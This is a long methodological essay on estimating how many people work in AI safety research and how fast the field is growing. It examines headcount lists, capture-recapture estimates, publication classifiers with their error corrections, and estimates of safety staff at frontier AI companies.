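Much of the second row comes from McAleese finding more organisations the second time, including a 20-FTE centre at Stanford that dates from 2018, rather than from growth. The 2022 count also had a row for 80 people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and did not work at a listed organisation. Many were independent researchers or students. The 2025 table includes hardly anyone of this kind, which makes growth look smaller. The two changes overlap, because some of the 80 were taking part in programmes such as MATS, which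 now has a row of its own.

With both changes left out, the total rises from 197 to 461, a factor of 2.3, compared with 2.2 for the published totals. So the claim that the field roughly doubled in three years holds up fairly well, although the two lists are quite different. The factor of 2.3 may be a little high, because a search as limited as 2022's would also have missed some of the newer organisations.

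### The backcast problem

McAleese's 2025 model includes a backcast, an estimate of the field's past size made from present-day data. It assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since the year it was founded. The table lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety FTEs and a founding date of 2010, so the model puts 30 safety researchers there in the company's first year.

The model gives 56 FTEs for 2015, more than half of them at DeepMind. A commenter who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese conceded that his 2015 figure of about 50 was too high. He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation grew linearly from 1 FTE to its present size. For the organisations in his table, this gives about 11 FTEs at DeepMind in 2015 and about 25 in the whole field, which fits the commenter's memory.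 McAleese pointed out that linear growth would be inaccurate for an organisation that hired quickly and then stopped growing.

The flat model also creates sudden jumps. Its total nearly doubles to 108 in 2016 because it adds five groups with that founding date, including OpenAI's, at their 2025 staff sizes. Overcounting researchers in the early years makes growth look slower than it was, so the 21% annual growth rate that McAleese fitted to these totals is probably too low for the period as a whole.

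Backcasts can also underestimate the field's past size. An organisation that closed years ago no longer has a team page, and someone who left the field in 2019 isn't on a current staff list. The 2025 table has only three closed entries, all from 2024. Archived team pages would help with both problems because they show who worked where in a given year. Checking the ten largest organisations this way would probably improve the historical series more than finding another ten small ones.

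Another commenter used McAleese's revisions to estimate how many people he was still missing. McAleese's figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 in his first count to over 100 in his second. If each new count finds people who have been working unnoticed for years, the present count must be missing similar people. Based on the size of past revisions, the commenter thought the true number was 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

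McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed the model, which in 2022 had assumed gradual staff growth. The new model seems to explain most of the revision. With gradual growth, the 2025 table gives only about 34 FTEs for 2016, so the increase to over 100 is weak evidence that the earlier count missed people.

The 143 FTEs at organisations missing from the first list are better evidence. If those organisations had already been at their present size in 2022, the first count would have missed about half as many FTEs as it included. They were presumably smaller then, and the "other" row included some of their people, so the real shortfall was smaller. If the 2025 list has a proportionally similar gap, it is missing fewer than about 300 FTEs, and the true total is around 900 at most.

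Kidd's figures also suggest a moderate gap. In a comment on his article, he mentions about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, while McAleese's two tables contain about 106 distinct active ones. The missing organisations are probably small. At five people each, they would add about 220 FTEs to the combined total of 1,100. These figures exclude academics who belong to no safety organisation, so the commenter's conclusion could still be right even though the revisions don't show it.

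### Other estimates and other sources

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites the total of 1,100 but says it may be an undercount, because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. That piece and 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* both estimate that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks.

The estimate of "a few thousand" is larger partly because it covers major AI risks in general. As 80,000 Hours describes them, these include biological weapons and small groups using AI to seize power, and not everyone counted works on the risk closest to alignment, which is AI systems that seek power themselves. The estimate is therefore compatible with the organisation's figure of around 1,000 people in alignment and control.

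Agreement between published estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who make them read one another's work and often use the same few sources. The earlier 80,000 Hours estimate was 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, or 300 people, which matches McAleese's rounded figure. A commenter on McAleese's first count thought that an even earlier 80,000 Hours figure of 300 was based on a single database, AI Watch. The more recent estimate of a "few thousand" starts from McAleese's own total, so it isn't an independent check on that total.

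#### Self-chosen labels

Researchers with a Google Scholar profile can list their fields of interest. McAleese found 45 profiles with the label "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. This source is quick to check and doesn't depend on anyone's list of organisations, so it can include academics that a count by organisation misses.

The labels have weaknesses as a measure of growth. A law professor who has written about algorithms for ten years may add "AI governance" once the term becomes fashionable, and people who move on to other topics have little reason to remove it. The label doesn't show how much time somebody spends on the subject, and staff who never publish may have no profile. The nearly sevenfold increase is evidence that the governance field has grown, but it doesn't establish the rate. Measuring growth in technical alignment research would require tracking different labels.

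#### Surveys

A survey can ask people how much of their time they spend on safety, which team pages leave out, but reaching the right people is difficult. *Fill out this census of everyone interested* invites anyone who wants to reduce AI risk to enter their details, which its organisers share with teams they think are making a positive contribution. This is useful for recruitment, but the respondents will include people who hope to enter the field, and researchers who already have good jobs in it have less reason to reply.

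Surveys of AI researchers in general don't rely on the safety community for data, but interest in safety is much more common than work on it. 80,000 Hours reports that 70% of respondents to a 2023 survey by Katja Grace wanted AI safety research to be prioritized more than it was.

Such a survey could be used to estimate the size of the field in full-time equivalents (FTEs) if it asked respondents how much of their working time they spend on safety. Suppose 1,000 out of 50,000 AI researchers answer, and their safety work adds up to 20 FTEs. Multiplying by 50 gives 1,000 FTEs for the whole population. But if people who work on safety are twice as likely to answer, the true number is about half that. The survey would need a high response rate, or at least a way to compare those who answered with those who didn't.

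#### Training-programme records

Fellowship records list who took part, so they are a good source of names. Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine technical and governance programmes. Clay thought these were a third to a half of all alumni, and that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. If both guesses are right, about 1,000 to 1,550 people now in the field came through these nine programmes alone.

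That is roughly as many people as McAleese's combined total of 1,100, which also has to include everyone who never did a fellowship. Either McAleese's total is too low or Clay's figure includes many people McAleese would not count, and probably both. Clay calls the 80% figure directional because it came from quick work with AI tools and a subjective judgement about which jobs count as AI safety.

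The missing profiles could also make the estimated share of people still in the field too high. MATS claims 446 alumni, but Clay found only 218. As a commenter pointed out, someone who has left the field has less reason to mention MATS on a profile. If 80% of the people Clay found are still in the field but only half of the others are, the share for MATS falls to 65%.

The programmes' own figures have similar gaps. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their results. At MATS it was 46%. She also points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the job. This matters less for a headcount, which includes everyone now in the field however they arrived. But it is a reason not to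 add this year's placements to last year's headcount, especially as some fellows were already working in the field and other people will have left it.

#### Figures for 2026

Only partial figures exist for 2026. The rough estimate in Olson's column covers AI companies and leaves out universities, non-profits and government institutes. Thomas-Walters quotes an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes during the year. This is around twice McAleese's 2025 figure for the whole field, but it measures people passing through training rather than people in jobs. Kidd says that deployed research talent grows by about 25% a year. At that rate, a field of 1,100 would gain 275 people in a year, or roughly one for every eight fellows. Even allowing for fellows who attend more than one programme or already have jobs in the field, the number of graduates is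 clearly a poor guide to the size of the workforce.

### Estimating the people on no list

Combining several lists and removing duplicates gives a better minimum, but it doesn't show how many people are on none of them. Ecologists have the same problem with fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry a mark. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of people:

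N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the estimated size of the whole population.

In a hypothetical example, an estimator finds 600 safety researchers on organisations' team pages and 400 who have presented papers at safety workshops, with 240 people on both lists. The first list contains 60% of the people on the second (240 out of 400). If it also contains 60% of everyone else in the field, the field would have 1,000 people (600 × 400 ÷ 240). The two lists together contain 760 different people, so another 240 would be on neither.

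The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. Lists of safety researchers usually break this assumption because they draw on one community. People who work at well-known safety non-profits also attend the workshops, join the fellowships and post on the same forums, while a professor in another country who works on the same problems may do none of these things. This makes the overlap, m, larger than it would be if the lists were independent, and since m is in the denominator, N comes out too low.

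The error can be large. Suppose the field in the example really has 2,000 people, 800 of whom belong to the community.

| | Community | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| On the list from team pages | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| On the list from workshops | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| On both lists | 238 | 2 | 240 |

Within each group the lists are independent. The team pages include 70% of all community members, and the same share (238 of 340) of the community members on the other list. But applying the estimator to the full lists of 600 and 400, with an overlap of 240, gives 1,000, half the true number. A larger sample from the same two sources would not help much, because people outside the community would remain just as hard to find.

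Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answers here, 800 and 1,200. But the second figure depends on only two people appearing on both lists. With one it would be 2,400, and with three it would be 800. A usable estimate for academics would require much longer lists, perhaps from conference papers and university staff pages, and someone would have to read enough of the work to decide who belongs in the field.

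The estimate can also be too high. If the estimator fails to recognise 40 of the 240 matches because people changed jobs or spelled their names differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200. Lists that hardly overlap by design cause even larger errors. A list of company staff and a list of university professors would have almost nobody in common, so the formula would give an enormous estimate of the field's size.

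Clay's fellowship records show how much the estimate depends on which lists are compared. He found 118 fellows from GovAI, which specialises in AI governance, and 84 from ERA, with 13 direct moves between the two. Treating those moves as the overlap gives a population of about 760. The same calculation for MATS and ERA, with 218 and 84 fellows and six moves, gives about 3,050. Neither number is a sensible estimate of the field, because fellows choose programmes by subject and having done one changes their chances of getting into the next. The overlap therefore depends on career choices and admissions as much as on the number of people.

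In McAleese's first count, only about eight of the 45 people with the "AI governance" label in 2022 worked outside the organisations he had already listed. His list therefore covered about 82% of these people (37 out of 45), but that figure applies only to researchers who used the label, and they were probably the easiest to find.

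## Counting the publications

Publication counts include many academics whom headcounts miss, because their papers are in public databases. The papers are also dated, so researchers can track growth in output without estimating past figures.

To count alignment publications, an estimator chooses a body of papers, defines the field, sorts the papers by that definition, checks a sample against human judgements and corrects the total for errors. The two main counts are ETO's and the conference tracker's, and neither includes a corrected total.

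### Choosing the papers

ETO searches a database of over 280 million scholarly articles assembled from five sources. The same work often appears first as a preprint and then in a journal. According to ETO's *Documentation*, software merges records that match on, for example, title and abstract, and dates the article by its earliest version. Without this step, the count would rise as more researchers posted preprints, even if the amount of research stayed the same.

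The conference tracker leaves out most AI research, but every paper in it is peer-reviewed and has an abstract. About half of the records in ETO's database, which covers all subjects, have no abstract, so a classifier would have little more than the title to use for those records.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a third approach, which follows citations. Its author asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find as many safety papers as it could, along with existing lists of them, and got about 350 papers. The author then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read the 3,000 or so it confidently classified as AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers.

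Following citations can turn up papers with unusual vocabulary, but the result depends on the starting list. It is also a poor way to measure growth, because a paper can cite only earlier work. If most of the starting papers came out after 2022, hardly any paper from 2020 could cite three of them. The author expects the database to be missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular.

### Sorting them

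The simplest way to sort papers is to search for keywords. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, warn that such searches take a long time to develop and can go stale. ETO used keywords only as a step towards a trained classifier:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not, using ETO's broad definition.
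2. ETO wrote 83 rules for guessing the answer. Most looked for words or patterns in the title, abstract or venue, or for publication dates. Another 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out belonged there.
3. The rules voted on a larger set of articles, including 15,000 that nobody had marked. Software combined the votes into "weak" labels, which are cheap but sometimes wrong.
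4. ETO trained a classifier on the weak labels, tested it on articles that staff had marked, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the database.

ETO lists publication year among the clues it thought would help to identify safety research. Using the year may well make individual labels more accurate, but it could distort estimates of the field's growth. If a recent date counts in an article's favour, the classifier will find more safety research in recent years even among articles with identical text. The effect may be small, since the rules mostly relied on other clues.

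Language models have greatly reduced the work of sorting articles by topic. Aiken and colleagues had Google's Gemini summarise each article in one sentence and then decide whether the summary fitted a topic. For research on large language models, precision was 88% and recall, the fraction of the relevant articles that Gemini found, was 100%. Recall for chip design was only 73%, so good results on one topic don't guarantee good results on another. The conference tracker's language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads only titles and abstracts.

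### Checking the results against people

In ETO's test, the classifier had 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall. The human labels are uncertain, because other researchers who independently labeled 256 of the articles agreed with the first reader only 75% of the time. ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were safety research. If that was also true of the 256, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.42. The classifier matched the staff's labels about 85% of the time, more often than the second readers did, but the two samples may not have been equally difficult.

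The same scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the test articles that were not safety research. It can't have made mistakes at that rate in AI research as a whole, because it flagged only about 2% of all AI articles. The rate was probably higher in the test set because ETO picked articles from places where safety research was likely to turn up, so many of them resembled safety research without being it. Such articles are much harder to reject than an ordinary paper on, say, predicting crop yields.

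ETO's precision figure doesn't apply to the 45,000 articles in its main count. Precision depends on how rare the topic is and how closely the other articles resemble it, and both were different in the test. Estimating error rates for a whole database requires a random sample from that database.

### What ETO found

ETO has published three editions of its count in the Research Almanac, its online tool for following research trends. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave the first total, about 30,000 articles.

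| Years covered | AI safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 315% | About 2% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 312% | About 2% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000, inferred from country shares | 66% in the United States, 365% in China | Nearly 3%, a rough calculation |

The last share comes from ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research. That implies a total of about 2 million, and 56,000 is 2.8% of that. This isn't clear evidence that the share is rising, because ETO put the number of AI articles in the first edition at 1.2 million, which means the share was already closer to 2.5% than to 2%.

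Comparing editions is risky because ETO rebuilt parts of the database between the second and the third. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that dropping one commercial source removed about 7% of publications, fairly evenly across regions and fields. The removal would, if anything, have lowered the total, so it doesn't explain the increase to 56,000.

ETO also replaced its method for identifying authors' organisations and countries, which probably explains why the third edition has fewer articles with an American author than the second. The second had about 13,500, or 30% of its articles. The third has 11,829, although its window is a year later and the field was growing. The drop is therefore not good evidence of a decline in American safety research.

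Delays in adding articles to the database also affect measured growth. ETO warns that the latest two years of its data may be materially incomplete. Growth of 312% means the 2023 count was 4.12 times the 2018 count. If the database was still missing 10% of the 2023 articles, the true factor was about 4.6, or growth of 358%.

### What the conference tracker found

The tracker has separate figures for each year of its 55,794 papers.

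| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS 2026 has not happened yet, so the count for 2026 will rise. The share of papers that are about safety is easier to compare with earlier years because it has been similar at the three conferences.

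Over all eight years the tracker's share is 4.2%. This is higher than ETO's figure, even though ETO's definition is broader, mostly because the two cover different dates. Three quarters of the tracker's safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, which ETO's tables don't cover. From 2019 to 2024 the tracker's share was 1.9%, below the 2.8% calculated from ETO's figures for the same years.

The two counts differ far more on growth. The tracker's annual number of safety papers rose 41-fold between 2019 and 2024, while ETO's count of American articles rose by two thirds and its count of Chinese articles rose less than fivefold. ETO started from a much larger base. If its count never fell in any year, its published total and growth rate imply between about 2,000 and 5,000 safety articles in 2018. ETO counts articles on fairness, explainability and robustness, which were established topics by then,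 whereas the three conferences had few papers on frontier systems and misalignment in 2019.

The tracker found only nine safety papers in 2019, so a few errors in that year would also change its growth rate a lot. The safety share rose 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but if the language model missed four papers in 2019 and none in 2026, the true rise was 17-fold. A series that starts in 2022 or 2023 would be more reliable.

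The tracker's developers say it is better seen as a record of safety research entering mainstream machine learning than as a study of the whole safety field. They also warn that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. The tracker doesn't rate papers' relevance to existential risk, because the developers found language models poor at judging this.

### Papers from outside the safety organisations

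The developers also searched the full texts for ties to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026 it was 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve, or 16%.

A fall from five out of nine would be weak evidence on its own, but the years in between also suggest a decline. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years have a tie. Excluding 2026, about 450 of 1,350 do, or a third. The developers call the decline slight, but a fall from a third to a sixth in 2026 seems larger than that.

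Known gaps in the search don't explain the result. The developers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations with safety organisations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. If all 45 papers they couldn't retrieve had a tie, the figure would be 20%. A more serious problem is that the list may lack newer organisations, which would lower the share of tied papers even if nothing else had changed.

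So most of the recent growth at these conferences came from researchers with no visible connection to the safety community. This supports the suspicion that headcounts by organisation miss many academics. The share of the field they miss could be smaller than five sixths, because safety organisations publish much of their work elsewhere and an outsider may write one safety paper and never return to the subject. It could also be larger, because a professor whose paper thanks a safety funder counts as connected even if no headcount includes her.

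### Correcting the count for classifier errors

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some safety papers, and it flags some papers that are not about safety. Recall measures the first kind. For the second, an estimator needs specificity, the fraction of non-safety papers that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. The share of papers it flags is then

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

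Solving this for the true share gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose that recall is 80%, specificity is 99%, and the true safety share rises from 0.3% to 8.3%. For 10,000 papers in each year, the classifier would produce these results:

| | Early year | Late year |
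|---|---|---|
| True safety papers | 30 (0.3%) | 830 (8.3%) |
| Safety papers flagged | 24 | 664 |
| Other papers flagged by mistake | 100 | 92 |
| All flagged papers | 124 (1.2%) | 756 (7.6%) |

The true share rose 28-fold, but the flagged share rose only about sixfold. In the early year, four out of five flagged papers are mistakes, even though the classifier correctly labels 99% of non-safety papers. When a topic is rare, even a small error rate on other papers can produce more false positives than there are papers on the topic.

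For the same reason, ETO's share is less certain than it looks. If the classifier flags 2% of AI articles and has 80% recall, the true share still depends heavily on its specificity, which nobody has measured for the whole database.

| Specificity | True safety share | Flagged articles that are really about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 99.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
| 99% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% | 25% |

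The tracker's specificity must be above 99%, at least for the early papers, because assuming 99% makes the formula give a negative share for 2019. The tracker flagged only nine papers that year, or 0.33% of the total, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly flagged no more than 0.33% of papers. At the same error rate, fewer than 40 of the 999 papers flagged in 2026 would be mistakes.

If recall and specificity stay the same, false positives can only make growth in a rising share look slower, as in the example. The measured share can exaggerate growth only if recall or specificity changes over time.

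#### How many papers to read

Correcting the classifier's count requires random samples of both the papers it flagged and the papers it didn't. Suppose someone reads 200 of the tracker's 999 flagged papers from 2026 and judges 170 to be about safety, which suggests that about 849 of the flagged papers are. They then read 500 of the 10,980 unflagged papers and find five about safety, or 1%, which suggests another 110. The corrected total is 959, of which the classifier found about 89% (its recall).

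The estimate of how many papers were missed is based on only five, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 36 to 255. A better sample would include more papers from the reliability and fairness classes, where missed safety papers are most likely to be, and fewer from general capabilities, with each class then weighted by its size.

For the early years, checking every flagged paper by hand works better than the correction, which is too sensitive to errors in specificity. In the example with 10,000 papers, an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity could move the early share from 0.3% to as little as 0.17% or as much as 0.43%. Measuring specificity that precisely would mean reading about 38,000 non-safety papers. The tracker flagged only 215 papers from 2019 to 2023, so one person could read all the abstracts in a few days.

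The published figure should come with the uncorrected count, the error rates and the number of papers used to estimate those rates. Outsiders can already do some of the checking, because CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, offers the safety classifier's predictions for individual articles in OpenAlex, a free database of research. The tracker's developers publish their instructions to the language model and its reasoning for every safety paper, but their summary of the results doesn't include precision or recall.

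### Errors that change over time

#### Old papers and new words

The definitions and rules were written recently, with recent research in mind. A keyword rule for "jailbreak" will match papers about attacks on chatbots but not a 2019 paper that describes a similar weakness in other terms. A language model depends less on exact words, but the tracker's emphasis on frontier systems could still lead it to put a method for protecting image classifiers in the reliability class and the same idea for chatbots in the safety class.

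If this halved recall for old papers, correcting for it would halve the measured growth. For example, if recall was 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2026, with no false positives, the tracker's corrected shares would be 0.8% and 10.4%, a rise of about 12.5-fold instead of 25-fold.

To measure the problem, a researcher could collect safety papers from reading lists and reviews written in 2019 and count how many the classifier flags. The researcher could also rewrite the abstracts of recent safety papers in the language of 2019 and run the classifier again.

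#### Relabelling

Researchers can also relabel their work without changing it. Once safety is fashionable with reviewers and funders, a group that has studied robustness for years has a reason to put "AI safety" in its next abstract. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that the term had also expanded beyond existential risk to issues such as bias, a change that some people in the field criticised and others welcomed.

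Classifiers that read only titles and abstracts are especially vulnerable to relabelling, because authors use titles and abstracts to promote their work. Vocabulary bias makes the early count too low and relabelling makes the late count too high, so both exaggerate growth.

The large number of papers from outside the safety organisations is consistent with both relabelling and a real movement of researchers into the field. Earlier papers by the same researchers could help to distinguish the two. If a group published much the same method in 2021 without mentioning safety, its 2026 paper adds little to the amount of safety research. Another test is to delete the sentences about motivation from a sample of abstracts and check whether the classifier still labels the abstracts as safety. If relabelling is widespread, neighbouring classes should also shrink as a share of all papers while safety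 grows.

Relabelling would have to be extreme to explain all of the tracker's growth. If 30% of the 2026 safety papers were old work under a new name, the share would still have risen from 0.3% to 5.8%, or 17.5-fold. Also assuming the halved recall for 2019 reduces the increase to roughly ninefold. These error rates are invented, but the calculation suggests that safety research grew much faster than the conferences, even if the 25-fold figure is far too high.

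#### Work published elsewhere

Conference proceedings leave out workshop papers, preprints, forum posts and company reports, which the tracker's developers consider a large part of safety research. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* notes that OpenAI's system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models, contain a large amount of its public safety work. ETO's database is broader, but it covers only journals, preprint servers and similar venues. Strauss and colleagues took papers by Anthropic and OpenAI from the companies' websites and combined them with OpenAlex data.

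This makes the field look smaller, but it distorts growth only if researchers change where they publish. If safety researchers produced 100 pieces of work every year but sent 10 to conferences in 2019 and 50 in 2026, the conference count would grow fivefold with no increase in research. Some of the tracker's growth may come from alignment researchers who used to write forum posts and now submit papers.

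Forum posts are hard to add. The citation-based database's author couldn't find a good systematic way to include them at first, and later turned to the Alignment Research Dataset, an existing collection of posts and papers. Even with a complete collection, someone would have to decide whether to count a two-page post the same as a conference paper.

#### Unequal papers

Conference papers also vary a lot in how much work they take. A two-year project by 20 people counts as one paper, and so does a student's small experiment. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes most papers in its database as not substantive and blames academic incentives to publish. This is one person's impression, partly about usefulness rather than effort, but it is a good reason not to convert the number of papers directly into a number of researchers.

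Weighting papers by citations is a rough method, but it can change comparisons between countries considerably. In ETO's latest tables, American safety articles average 48 citations each and Indian ones 13, so the fivefold American lead in articles becomes about a 19-fold lead in citations. But India's output grew so fast that many of its articles are recent and have had little time to be cited. Comparing articles only with others from the same year would remove much of this effect, although a highly cited paper may still have taken less work than an obscure one.

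## Estimating the safety share of staff at AI companies

Frontier labs don't publish how many of their employees work on safety, so outsiders have to estimate it. The best-known estimate, from Olson's Bloomberg column, is that 373 of more than 11,000 employees (about 3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety. McAleese's 2025 list has only 85 people at the first three companies and no row for xAI.

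### How Olson got 373

Olson first asked the labs for staff numbers, but they declined. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. According to the full text of her column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It looked for people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure or stop them from sending users into psychosis. This is roughly a middle count of staff, though it includes some product operations and ordinary security work.

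Glass.ai deliberately included doubtful cases, such as people with generic titles like "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug bounty participants are mostly outsiders, so some may be in the 373 but not in the 11,000, which would make the share too high. Employees who post little about their work online would make it too low.

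OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic objected that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people there work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI, and that all its key teams do safety work. An objection without a number is hard to assess, but an estimator can at least calculate how much Glass.ai would have to have missed:

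true number = number found × precision ÷ recall

If 80% of the 373 really work on safety, and Glass.ai found 60% of all safety staff, the true number is about 500, or 4.5% of 11,000. With the same 80% precision, the share would reach 10% only if Glass.ai had found just 27% of safety staff. The share of people whose main job is safety is therefore probably below 10%, though the companies may well be right that the count is too low.

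A small share of staff can also get a lot done. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

### Why the 2025 list is so much lower

| | McAleese's list, 2025 | Figures from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 (unverified) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | About 50 (by subtraction) |
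| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 (unverified) |

Of the 2026 figures, only the figure of 119 comes from the text of Olson's column. The numbers for OpenAI and xAI come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column that gives no source for them. If these numbers are correct and consistent with Glass.ai's total, the two estimates differ by a factor of 13 for OpenAI, 3 for Anthropic and less than 2 for Google DeepMind.

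A safer comparison does not rely on Mentat's figures. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from Olson's total leaves 254 people at the other three companies, while McAleese has 45. This is still more than a fivefold difference.

Much of the gap comes from the definition of safety staff. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese counted only full-time technical safety teams, so someone who reviews abuse of ChatGPT or protects its users' mental health could be in Olson's count but not in his. This may also explain why the gap is widest for OpenAI, since a company with a very popular chatbot needs a lot of product safety staff. McAleese's non-technical table lists another 10 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has no row for Anthropic. Adding them would raise his OpenAI figure to 25 and reduce the gap there from 13-fold to eightfold.

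The methods differ too, since McAleese relied partly on research output, which is a poor guide to the number of people who don't publish. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI looks low even for technical research alone. It would allow about two people for each of the seven safety subteams and projects that OpenAI named in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which included interpretability, oversight and control, and work against scheming.

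The six months between the two estimates account for much less of the difference. Even if OpenAI had doubled its safety staff in that time, the figures would still differ more than sixfold.

Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise his total for the whole technical field from 604 to about 890. This shows how much the total depends on three rows of his table, but the new figure isn't a better estimate of the field because it mixes two definitions.

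### What companies disclose

A lab's website usually names its safety teams without listing everyone in them. Counting the people named on a team's papers, excluding outside collaborators and people who have left, gives a rough minimum for its size. Job titles are of limited help because a "member of technical staff" may study deceptive models or make training faster. Searching only for titles with "safety" or "alignment" misses many safety researchers, while including every generic title adds capability researchers.

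Company statements often cover too many people, which is the opposite of the problem with team pages. Anthropic's statement that safety is part of all its key teams may be true, but converting it into FTEs requires knowing how much time those teams spend on safety.

Job adverts are public and dated, but they show vacancies rather than staff, so a fully staffed team would not appear in them. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. They warn that one advert may lead to ten hires or none. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, around 50 of them in research.

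The most direct approach is to ask the companies, as the Future of Life Institute does. It asks them to name each team that focuses mainly on technical safety research, describe its work and give its approximate number of technical full-time equivalents (FTEs). Companies are supposed to distinguish product safety from longer-term research and count each person once. Full answers would settle most of the questions in this section, but few companies have given any numbers.

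| Survey | Companies that responded | Safety staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3 of 7: OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu | xAI: 4 |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | Z.ai: 20 to 30 |
| July 2026 | 5 of 9: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | Z.ai: more than 10 |

In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, xAI reported three people working on a combination of long-term research, jailbreak prevention and filters, and one working on product safety. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, considered the matter confidential. In the latest survey, for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and the table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey.

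Z.ai's two numbers cover different teams, and neither is usable as a strict count of safety staff. The 20 to 30 people in December were in its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. The "10+" in July were in a single "Safety Center" that works on product safety. Post-training includes a lot of ordinary product improvement, so leaving it out could account for the whole drop between December and July.

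Companies have some reason to return the survey, because taking part is one of the index's indicators. But they can return it without disclosing staff numbers, and a low number might embarrass them.

### When teams change

Former employees know what their colleagues worked on, which can't be learned from job titles or a web crawler. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, drew on such knowledge to estimate that nearly half of the company's long-term safety staff had left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 were left by August 2024. Kokotajlo had quit in April and was a public critic of the company, so his figures are informed but not current or neutral.

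His estimate also measures departures from a particular group of people rather than the change in the team's size. Fourteen departures out of 30 is a loss of 47%. If OpenAI had hired ten new AGI safety researchers in the same months, the loss from the original group would still be 47%, but the team would have shrunk only from 30 to 26, or 13%. Neither figure includes staff who worked on the safety of existing models.

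OpenAI's reorganisation complicates the count further. In May 2024 the two leaders of its Superalignment team resigned and the company dissolved the team. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining members had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. A headcount that tracked the team by name would drop to zero in 2024, although some of the work continued.

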